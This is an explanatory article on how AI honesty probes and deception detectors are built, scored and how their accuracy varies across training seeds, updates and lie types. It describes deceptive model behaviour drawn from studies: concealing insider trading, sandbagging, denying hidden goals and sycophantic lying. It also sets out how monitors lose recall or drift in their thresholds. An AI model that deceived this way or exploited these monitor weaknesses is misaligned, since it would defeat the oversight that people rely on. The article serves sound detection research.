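# How Honesty Probes and Deception Detectors Vary Across Training Seeds of One Architecture

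## What is an honesty probe, and what would it mean for one to hold across training runs?

An honesty probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and scores whether the model is being truthful or deceptive. Probes use activations because language models sometimes make claims that they contradict when asked in another way, and the text alone may not reveal this, since a competent lie looks like an honest answer.

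Researchers usually build and test a probe on one model, meaning one set of trained weights. But training is partly random. If a developer runs the same procedure twice and changes only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices, the two models may do equally well on every benchmark and still differ internally. Developers also keep training their models and fine-tune them for new purposes. Researchers don't yet know whether a probe that works on one of these models also works on another. Few studies address this directly for honesty, so much of the evidence has to come from related work.

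### How a linear probe works

Current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. An activation vector, h, is a copy of this list for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta used in much of this research, h has 8,192 entries.

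Researchers first used probing as a diagnostic technique, to learn what information a simple classifier could extract from a network and at which layer (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Its use as a safety monitor is more recent.

A linear probe turns h into a single score:

s = w · h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h. To compute a score, the probe multiplies each entry by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. It raises a flag if the score is at or above a chosen threshold. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

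To find w, a researcher collects activations from responses with known labels, some deceptive and some honest. The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

w = (mean deceptive activation) − (mean honest activation)

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a difference of this kind to separate true from false statements, such as those about which country a city is in. The other common method is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability of deception, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). It searches for the w and b that make the known labels as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log p over the deceptive examples and −log(1 − p) over the honest ones.

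Difference in means and logistic regression can return different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second feature, unrelated to truth, whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. The feature varies equally among true and false statements, so it cancels out of the difference in means, but it does affect logistic regression. On data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly, logistic regression moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is tilted in a way that reduces the unrelated feature's influence.

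A made-up two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter when a model is retrained. Deception contributes (1, 0) to an activation, honesty contributes (−1, 0), and the unrelated feature adds or subtracts (0.5, 0.5). The difference in means points along (1, 0), and the widest-margin direction is (1, −1), 45 degrees away. Both separate the examples without error. Now suppose retraining moves the unrelated feature to (0.5, −0.5) but leaves the representation of deception unchanged. The old difference-in-means probe still makes no mistakes, but the old logistic probe gives some lies and some honest answers the same score of 0.

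Real activation spaces seem to contain many usable directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fitted a probe, removed the direction it had found and fitted another. They counted about 20 directions that encode deception in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. The w in any one probe is therefore one of several possible directions, and it depends on the training examples, the method, the layer and the tokens. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared such options on Llama-3.3-70B and chose logistic regression at layer 33, with activations averaged over the tokens of a response.

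### AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Suppose a probe scores ten responses from one model. The five lies get 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3. The five honest answers get 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Five lies and five honest answers make 25 pairs. The lies at 9, 8 and 7 each score higher than all five honest answers, the lie at 5 scores higher than four of them, and the lie at 3 scores higher than three. The lie therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means that honest answers tend to score higher than lies.

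A monitor also needs a threshold, which AUROC does not supply. The usual approach is to fix a tolerable rate of false alarms and measure the share of lies that score above the resulting threshold, called recall at a fixed false-positive rate. A threshold of 4.5 catches four lies in five but also flags one honest answer in five (the one at 6), so recall is 80% at a false-positive rate of 20%. Avoiding false alarms entirely requires a threshold above 6, which lowers recall to 60%. Published work often uses a false-positive rate of 1%, since most of what a deployed model writes is presumably honest and even a few false alarms per hundred responses could outnumber the real cases.

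### A running example on Llama-3.3-70B

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built probes that several later groups have re-implemented. They tried two training sets. One pairs two copies of the same true scientific fact, the first following an instruction to be honest and the second an instruction to be dishonest. Because the fact is worded identically in both, any difference in the activations over those words must come from the instruction. The other set consists of short role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They used logistic regression on each set to find w.

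Two papers differ slightly in how they describe what is meant to be the same probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that trains on every token of the stated fact except the last five. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving cut the last five words from each fact and trained on the last five tokens of what remained. The difference gives some idea of how much a procedure has to specify before anyone can repeat it on another model.

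Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic settings where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct behaves deceptively, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming in a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers called these results promising for monitoring but insufficient for a robust defence.

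Even on this one model, the probe's results call for caution. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own work, lists cases where the probe fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. The team suspects that the probe responds partly to text about deception, whether or not anyone is deceiving. Cooney and colleagues found a separate problem with the threshold. The released code set it at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary chat responses, but the method as described averages the scores within each response first and sets the threshold on those averages. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC would not show this change because it uses no threshold.

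Meta released one set of weights under the name Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so testing the probe on that model cannot show how much the probe's performance depends on that particular training run.

### Truth probes and deception probes

People use the phrase "lie detector" for probes with different targets. A truth probe classifies statements as true or false, while a deception probe is meant to classify whether a model is misleading someone. A false statement isn't always deceptive, because the model may simply be mistaken, and a model can also mislead someone with carefully chosen truths. Lying is related to both falsehood and deception. Under the definition used in most of this literature, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false.

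A probe for one target may do badly on another. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, and found that each transferred well to the others. On sycophantic lying, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user, the same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction seems to exist in that model, but training on a narrow set of examples doesn't find it.

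Von Klinski and colleagues studied what probes may detect instead of honesty. They had models answer questions in personas such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its default role. A re-implementation of the contrasting-instructions probe reached an AUROC of 0.862 on Llama-3.3-70B when the true answers came from a plain assistant prompt and the false ones from a persona prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. Further tests suggested that many probes respond to whether the model is obeying its instructions, which usually correlates with honesty in the training data. After retraining, a probe that relies on such a correlate depends on both the representation of honesty and its link to the correlate staying the same.

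The two targets also differ in whether their labels depend on the model. "Paris is in France" is true whichever model reads it, so one set of labelled statements can serve any number of models. Whether a statement is a lie depends on both the statement and the model making it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked two models about a hidden goal that only one had been trained to pursue. Both denied having the goal in near-identical transcripts, but only the model trained to pursue it was lying.

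### What counts as the same setup, trained again

At least four different events can give an evaluator a new model with an old name or an old design.

- **A new pretraining seed.** Pretraining is the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, starting from random weights. A new seed changes those starting weights and usually the order of the data. The two finished models share an architecture and no weights, and nothing obliges them to use the same coordinates for the same concept.
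- **A new fine-tuning seed.** Fine-tuning starts from weights that already exist. Two runs with the same data and method can still differ in the order of the examples, or in the initial values of the small matrices that LoRA (low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning) adds to the frozen weights.
- **A later checkpoint.** The developer lets the same run continue and saves the weights again. No random choice restarts, but the weights have moved.
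- **A new fine-tuning recipe.** The developer changes something on purpose, such as the data, the objective or the length of training.

Only changing the model's training seed, with everything else fixed, isolates the effect of chance. A later checkpoint or a new training recipe mixes chance with a deliberate change, though deployers meet these cases most often. The probe can also have its own seed, which usually determines which examples it trains on. Varying that seed does not change the monitored model, so it cannot show what a second training run would do.

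### Four tests of whether a probe holds

"The probe still works" can mean several things, and some are much easier to satisfy than others. It helps to give them names.

The *refit test* is the least demanding. A researcher repeats the whole probing procedure on the new model, collecting new activations and fitting a new w without using the old one, then checks whether the new probe separates lies from honest answers. If it does, this shows that the new model also encodes the distinction in a form that a simple classifier can use.

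The *frozen-probe test* applies the original w and b to the new model's activations. AUROC can measure whether the probe passes, and a pass means that the direction itself has carried over.

The *threshold test* also keeps the old threshold and checks whether it still gives the intended false-alarm rate. It must be used alongside the frozen-probe test, because a probe could in principle keep its false-alarm rate, which depends only on honest responses, and lose all ability to recognise lies.

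The *same-examples test* is the strictest, because it requires the probe to flag the same individual transcripts on both models, and matching totals are not enough. The comparison only makes sense if both models process the same text and the label is the same for both.

The ten invented responses show how a probe can pass one test and fail the next. Take the original model and two retrained ones, with the probe and the threshold of 4.5 frozen throughout:

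| | Original model | Retrained model B | Retrained model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of lies L1 to L5 | 9, 8, 7, 5, 3 | 12, 11, 10, 8, 6 | 3, 8, 7, 5, 9 |
| Scores of honest answers H1 to H5 | 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 9, 7, 5, 4, 3 | 2, 4, 6, 1, 0 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Lies above 4.5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Honest answers above 4.5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Lie below the threshold | L5 | none | L1 |
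| False alarms | H1 | H1, H2, H3 | H3 |

In model B, every score has risen by 3. The ranking is unchanged, so the frozen-probe test shows nothing wrong, but the false-alarm rate has tripled from 20% to 60%. In model C, all the summary figures match the original, but the probe now misses L1, the lie it used to score highest, and wrongly flags H3 instead of H1. That change might not matter to a developer who only wants to know how often a model lies, but it would matter to an investigator who acts on single flags.

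Work on other kinds of probe suggests that these gaps are real. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze safety monitors for categories such as harmful requests and personal data, then fine-tuned the underlying models. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in about 43% of cases, and retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. The monitors therefore often failed the frozen-probe test but mostly passed the refit test. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes for harmful prompts across public model updates and found a pattern close to model B. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. Neither study looked at honesty or retrained a model from a new pretraining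 seed.

### Why refitting does not settle the matter

One could object that frozen probes are unnecessary, because fitting a linear classifier takes little compute and whoever deploys a new model can fit a new probe instead of reusing the old one. Many researchers already do this. Cooney and colleagues trained their probes separately for each model they examined, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes an audit with a separate lie probe for each of four open-weight models.

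Fitting a probe takes labelled examples, and checking it takes labelled lies. Lies told on instruction are easy to produce, but a monitor most needs to catch the lies that a deployed model tells without being asked. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers currently lack examples of such deception that they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. They see three obstacles.

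A model can appear to lie when it is only responding to a cue. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice has probably learned to react to that name and isn't trying to make Alice believe something false. The same doubt applies to "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears.

An apparent lie may also be role-play. The insider-trading scenario, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use for some of their test cases, instructs the model to act as a trading bot named Alpha, so it is unclear whether the model is deceiving its boss in the story or following an instruction to play a character who does. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some prompts from a popular lying benchmark and asked who had probably written them, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer.

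The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed the model's belief about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen sincere. A naive scheme would label the claim a lie because it contradicts the model's answers elsewhere.

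These labels also transfer poorly between models. In an early version of one dataset, a user says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon and asks for a single letter in reply. A wrong letter looks like a protective lie. But Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which is hardly deception. Another model given the same prompt might not reveal its intent. Smith and colleagues warn that an evaluation built for one model must be checked by hand before it is used on another. The four-model audit shows the practical effect, since it had data on all three held-out types of lie for Llama, two each for Mistral and Qwen, and one for Gemma.

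Some researchers try to get around the shortage with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour. Smith and colleagues consider these useful but doubt that they remove the difficulty, because fine-tuning shapes what a model does and someone still has to establish what it believes. Cooney and colleagues point to a circularity. Showing that a model secretly believes something other than what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so a model organism qualifies only if some method can already expose its lies.

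Results on such models also show that a refitted probe can still fail. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. They refitted a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type on each model, using statements of fact that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probes' median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, with 0.5 as chance) was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on lies the models were trained to tell. Median AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probes still tended to score lies above honest answers, even though their thresholds barely separated the two.

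Hollinsworth and colleagues have since obtained considerably better results. They collected 163,016 transcripts in which a reader can tell from the conversation, sometimes with the help of common knowledge, whether the final answer is false, so the same labels can be used for any reasonably competent model. They then trained a more elaborate probe, which combines many layers and tokens, separately on each of eight model organisms, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. They suspect that this last model did not believe it had the hidden goal.

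This partly weakens the argument from missing labels. If falsehoods that anyone can verify are good enough training material, getting labels to fit a probe may be manageable, but labels to check it are harder to get. Hollinsworth and colleagues could calculate those eight figures because somebody had planted the goals and knew which denials were false. The spread from 0.63 to 0.997 appeared among organisms that all started from one base model, and no comparable figure exists for a deployed model whose goals nobody planted.

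A probe's false-positive rate is easier to measure than its recall because honest responses are plentiful. Shire and Kim showed for harmful-prompt probes that resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brings the false-positive rate back to its target without new labels. Measuring recall requires known positives. Old positives still work for a harmful-prompt probe, because a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, but a response that was a lie from an earlier model may not be a lie from the current one. An evaluator therefore has to use other training runs to estimate what share of the deployed model's lies a probe will catch. Any variation in that share between runs adds to the estimate's error, even when the probe itself is new.

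## What do the error bars in published probe results measure?

Papers on honesty probes often report a score as a mean and standard deviation over several seeds, for example 0.94 ± 0.02. Researchers usually load one set of model weights and repeat only the fitting and testing of the probe, which takes little compute. The standard deviation therefore almost never shows how much the score would vary if the developer trained the model again.

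Fitting the most common probes involves no randomness. The difference in means is a fixed calculation, and logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so two fits to the same examples return the same weights apart from rounding. A new seed can change only how the examples are split between training and test. The five seeds in Duan's study of model updates are also seeds for the probe.

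### Seeds that reshuffle the examples

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained truth probes on 11 open-weight models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their three seeds controlled how they split the questions into training and test sets, assigned them to cross-validation folds, and sampled text for a competing method. The standard deviation of AUROC across seeds was under 0.02 for 10 of the 11 models, which suggests that with several hundred questions, the choice of training questions had little effect on the probe's performance.

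The study's significance tests use the same seeds to compare probes with a method based on the model's uncertainty about its output. A significant result should hold for new splits of the same questions, but it isn't evidence that the result would hold if the models were retrained. AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across the 11 models, but this range doesn't measure variation between training runs of one model, because the models come from five families and differ in size and training data, and the study includes only one training run of each.

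When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the standard deviation across seeds rose to about 0.20 on some transfers for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that a mismatch between dataset and model may be the reason. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so an evaluator who compared two training runs on such a transfer, with one split for each, could find a gap of 0.20 that came entirely from the splits.

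Small test sets have a similar effect. Suppose a test set contains 17 honest dialogues and 41 deceptive ones. Each honest dialogue appears in one seventeenth of the pairs used to compute AUROC, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers the score by almost 0.06. If the probe's true AUROC is 0.93, a standard approximation gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 from the choice of test dialogues alone. Scores from a handful of random splits could easily range from 0.88 to 0.97.

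### A stable AUROC can hide an unstable threshold

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain unusually clearly what their seeds vary in *TRACE*, which detects harmful responses rather than dishonesty. The detector passes a language model's activations through a small recurrent network as the model writes. They trained it with three seeds on each of six combinations of model and dataset, keeping the language model's weights frozen and reusing the detector's dictionary of activation patterns from the first seed. They describe the result as detector variation with a fixed representation.

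On Qwen3-8B and one of the two datasets, AUROC for completed responses averaged 0.9837, with a standard deviation of 0.0008. The false-positive rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5 averaged 6.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The main results use only the first seed, which had a false-positive rate of 8.8%. The three detectors have nearly the same AUROC, but their false-positive rates differ enough that someone reviewing the false alarms would notice.

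In the threshold test for retrained models, if the false-positive rate rises from 6% to 9% after an update and the evaluator has also fitted a new detector, the new detector's seed could account for the whole increase. Keeping the old detector frozen rules out that explanation.

### Random restarts in unsupervised truth probes

In one early method, the fitting procedure itself was a large source of variation. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find out what a model represents as true without giving the probe any labels. They turned each yes–no question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. After subtracting the average activation of each group, they looked for a direction that assigns the statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The search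 minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Two probabilities of 0.5 also add up to one, so the second term rewards a confident answer.

The search starts from a random direction, so different runs can produce different probes. Burns and colleagues ran it 10 times for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss, which can be computed without labels. The probes' mean accuracy over five models and ten datasets was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. The standard deviation reported for the probes, 3.2 points, measures variation between prompt wordings, not between random restarts.

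Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, measured how much CCS accuracy varies between restarts when the model and data stay the same. For each of nine datasets, they fitted CCS from 30 random starting points on one layer of Llama-2-7b. On simple statements about cities, accuracy was 98–99% from every start. On a dataset of natural-language inference questions, it ranged from 49% to 90%, and on another, labelled ent_bank, from 48% to 94%. The medians on these two were 86% and 93%, so at least half the starts did well, but the worst did no better than guessing.

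Their fix drops the random start. Where x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations of the two statements in a pair, they look for the direction n of length one that makes the following sum as negative as possible:

Σ (n · x⁺)(n · x⁻)

The product is large and negative when the two statements lie far from zero on opposite sides. Finding the best n is an eigenvalue problem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly. On the unstable datasets, the resulting accuracy fell between that of the worst and best CCS runs.

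The calculation also returns the next-strongest directions and how strongly each one separates the pairs. One direction usually separated them much more strongly than the rest where CCS was reliable, while several directions were closer in strength where it was not. For example, on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The data contained more than one contrast, and a method without labels could not identify which one the researchers wanted.

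A repeatable method can therefore give different results when the model is retrained. If two directions separate the pairs almost equally well, a small change in the model's weights could change which one separates them better. The exact method would then return the sentiment direction on one training run and the truth direction on the next, with an error bar of zero over probe seeds in both runs.

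### Which choices in building a probe matter most

Training a supervised deception probe involves many choices besides the random start. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, to see which choices affect performance. Starting from the Goldowsky-Dill probe, which uses contrasting instructions, they varied the wording of the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens whose activations the probe averages. They scored every probe on a validation set of 150 responses from three deception datasets.

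They then ran an analysis of variance, which adds up the squared distance of every probe's score from the overall mean and works out how much of the total is associated with each choice. They repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Source of variation | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
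| Unexplained | 23.6% | about 18% |

Natarajan and colleagues argue that the instruction pair determines what kind of deceptive intent the probe learns to recognise, whereas new facts change only the subject matter. Their results on individual datasets fit this explanation. On a dataset from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, the default instruction pair reached an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A pair that describes dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

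The percentages depend on which options the researchers tried. On Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, all in the middle or later part of the network. When Cho and colleagues swept one model from its first layer, AUROC went from 0.52 to 0.92, and a sweep like that would give the layer a much larger share. The 57 instruction pairs that Natarajan and colleagues wrote were very diverse, and included seven controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. If the sweep behind the percentages used those controls, they would raise the instruction pair's share.

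The table does not measure variation between training runs, because one analysis used a single copy of Gemma and the other a single copy of Llama. The unexplained 23.6% does not include that variation either, since it also describes probes on one fixed set of weights. The results are still a reason for caution when comparing runs. If two teams each fit a "standard" deception probe to their own copy of a model but word the instructions differently, they have changed the most influential choice in the table along with the training run.

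### How much a detector loses when the type of lie changes

Differences between training runs are most usefully compared with the drop in a detector's performance on a type of lie that was not in its training data, because several groups have measured that drop and it is usually large.

Natarajan and colleagues tested their default probe on ten datasets and report a mean AUROC of 0.689 with a standard deviation of 0.165. This standard deviation measures the spread between datasets, so the same notation has yet another meaning here. Some of the datasets come from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark of honest and deceptive responses in six scenarios. The default probe reached 0.984 on one Liars' Bench dataset, where the prompt includes an explicit instruction to lie. Choosing the instruction pair with the best average performance on the validation data raised the mean across all ten datasets only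 to 0.721, while choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, cite the Liars' Bench study as finding that detectors do not generalise across types of lie. Their own project, run with Anthropic, tested whether this was because earlier detectors had often learned from lies that the monitored model did not produce itself, which might have taught them the wrong features. They instead put open-weight models in 12 settings that tend to draw out lies and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half the lie types to answer whether they had lied, and tested them on the other half.

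AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. In one of the few successful transfers, a detector trained on a model denying that it could draw with text characters also caught a model playing chess badly on purpose. In both cases the model pretends to lack an ability. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting.

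The labels are a weak point. An answer given under pressure counted as a lie only if it contradicted what the model said when asked neutrally. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with all the background information and changed about 25% of the labels. It changed 46% for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it believes it wrote the message itself. The review is also uncertain, because the team checked GPT-5 against a human on at most ten examples per category. Agreement ranged from 60% to 100%.

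A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, in equal proportion among lies and honest answers, a detector with a true AUROC of A will appear to have

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

Random label errors probably don't explain the lower scores on unseen lie types. A perfect detector would score 1 − e, so an e of 25% would give 0.75, the top of the range for those types. But the 0.95 on familiar types would then be out of reach, since it requires that no more than about 5% of the reviewed labels be randomly wrong. Systematic errors are harder to exclude. If the judge distinguishes lying from confusion differently in each setting, a detector can learn the rule for one setting, score well there, and then fail elsewhere partly because the rule is different.

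Yoo and Skapars (2026) found losses of a similar size with activation probes in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, all with one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison, they also trained probes directly on each of the three datasets. The table shows their results alongside those of Hopkins and colleagues and those of two of the truth probes from Cho and colleagues, which were trained on TruthfulQA and tested on three other question sets.

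| Detector and test | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, unfamiliar data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues, Gemma 3, unseen lie types | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Yoo and Skapars, insider trading, report | 0.936 | 0.706 | 0.23 |
| Yoo and Skapars, insider trading, confirmation | 0.950 | 0.874 | 0.08 |
| Yoo and Skapars, sandbagging | 0.869 | 0.606 | 0.26 |
| Cho and colleagues, Qwen2-7B, other question sets | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.24 |
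| Cho and colleagues, Mistral-7B, other question sets | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.54 |

Probe scores commonly drop by 0.2 or more when the model tells an unfamiliar kind of lie, at least ten times the 0.02 that Cho and colleagues saw between splits of one dataset. A difference of 0.05 between two training runs on the same large test set would be more than reshuffling the examples normally produces, but much less than that drop. A comparison between runs has to hold the type of lie constant, or the effect of changing it will hide the difference between runs.

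More varied training data can recover some of the loss. When Cho and colleagues trained on several question sets and tested on a held-out one, AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 on the instruction-tuned models. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that a general direction exists but training on narrow data fails to find it.

Yoo and Skapars tested which parts of a probe carry over to new data. They split the role-playing activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. They then added components to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset, but trained the probe's weights only on role-playing data. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the new dataset. This search uses labels from the new dataset, so it shows what is possible but can't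 be used on an unknown type of lie.

A probe restricted to the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did about as well on new data as the full probe, so those components were not the ones that transferred. To find better ones without labels from the new dataset, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the highest- and lowest-scoring examples for each component and asked it to rate how general the contrast seemed. Using the 19 components with the best ratings raised AUROC on the insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, which is 78% of the gain from the search. On sandbagging, it raised AUROC from 0.606 to 0.662, or 25% of the gain from the search. Yoo and Skapars think this share was smaller because sandbagging is the least like role-playing of the three.

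## Why can equally accurate models and probes disagree on new cases?

Training data rarely determines everything about a model, so two models can fit the same examples equally well, get the same score on a test set of the same kind, and still treat unfamiliar inputs differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea in its present form. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favours one of these models over the others, so incidental choices such as the seed determine which one the developer gets.

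One of their examples needs no neural network. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal the growth rate but neither β nor D. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.45 with a D of 4. Both fit the early data equally well, yet the standard model then puts the peak at 30% of the population for the first pair and about 12% for the second.

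D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. One classifier for skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. Any model that fits such data well should learn to use the ink, so retraining would reproduce the failure. Failures caused by underspecification vary from run to run. Honesty detectors' losses of 0.2 or more on unfamiliar lies could be of either kind, because nobody retrained the monitored models to find out.

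### Retraining with only the seed changed

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model several times, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the seed. They confirm that the copies score about equally on the ordinary test set, then compare them on stress tests, which are datasets designed to check a particular property, such as whether an image classifier still classifies blurred images correctly. The evidence of underspecification is strongest when the copies differ a lot on the stress test, their ordinary scores don't predict the differences, and the differences are too systematic to be noise.

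They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one pretrained checkpoint. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.759 (0.001) | 0.862 (0.001) |
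| Pixelated | 0.197 (0.024) | 0.555 (0.008) |
| Altered contrast | 0.091 (0.008) | 0.462 (0.019) |
| Motion blur | 0.100 (0.007) | 0.515 (0.008) |
| Altered brightness | 0.607 (0.003) | 0.723 (0.002) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 0.259 (0.002) | 0.520 (0.005) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about three times as much when the brightness changed. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. BiT copies varied less than ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images but more when the contrast changed, so a larger model and more data changed which corruptions revealed the differences between copies but did not remove them.

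Thresholds can also be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting weights at fine-tuning. They compared the classifiers' calibration curves, which show how predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. Two classifiers had nearly identical curves on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different curves on a fifth. A threshold that gave both classifiers the same error rates on the first four types could therefore give them different error rates on the fifth.

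McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a much wider spread in a language task. They fine-tuned one pretrained checkpoint of BERT, an early transformer, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the final classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test data.

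The next test used sentence pairs designed to catch the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66% across copies, with a mean of 19%. On pairs with a passive verb, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", no copy got more than 4% right. Whether the shortcut made a copy fail therefore depended on the seed for the first construction, while all copies failed on the second.

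The copies may also fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that divided the 100 models into those that use syntax and those that treat a sentence roughly as a bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so moving between them in weight space passes through worse models. If honesty representations split in this way, a mean and standard deviation over a few runs would describe them badly, and a small sample could miss one group.

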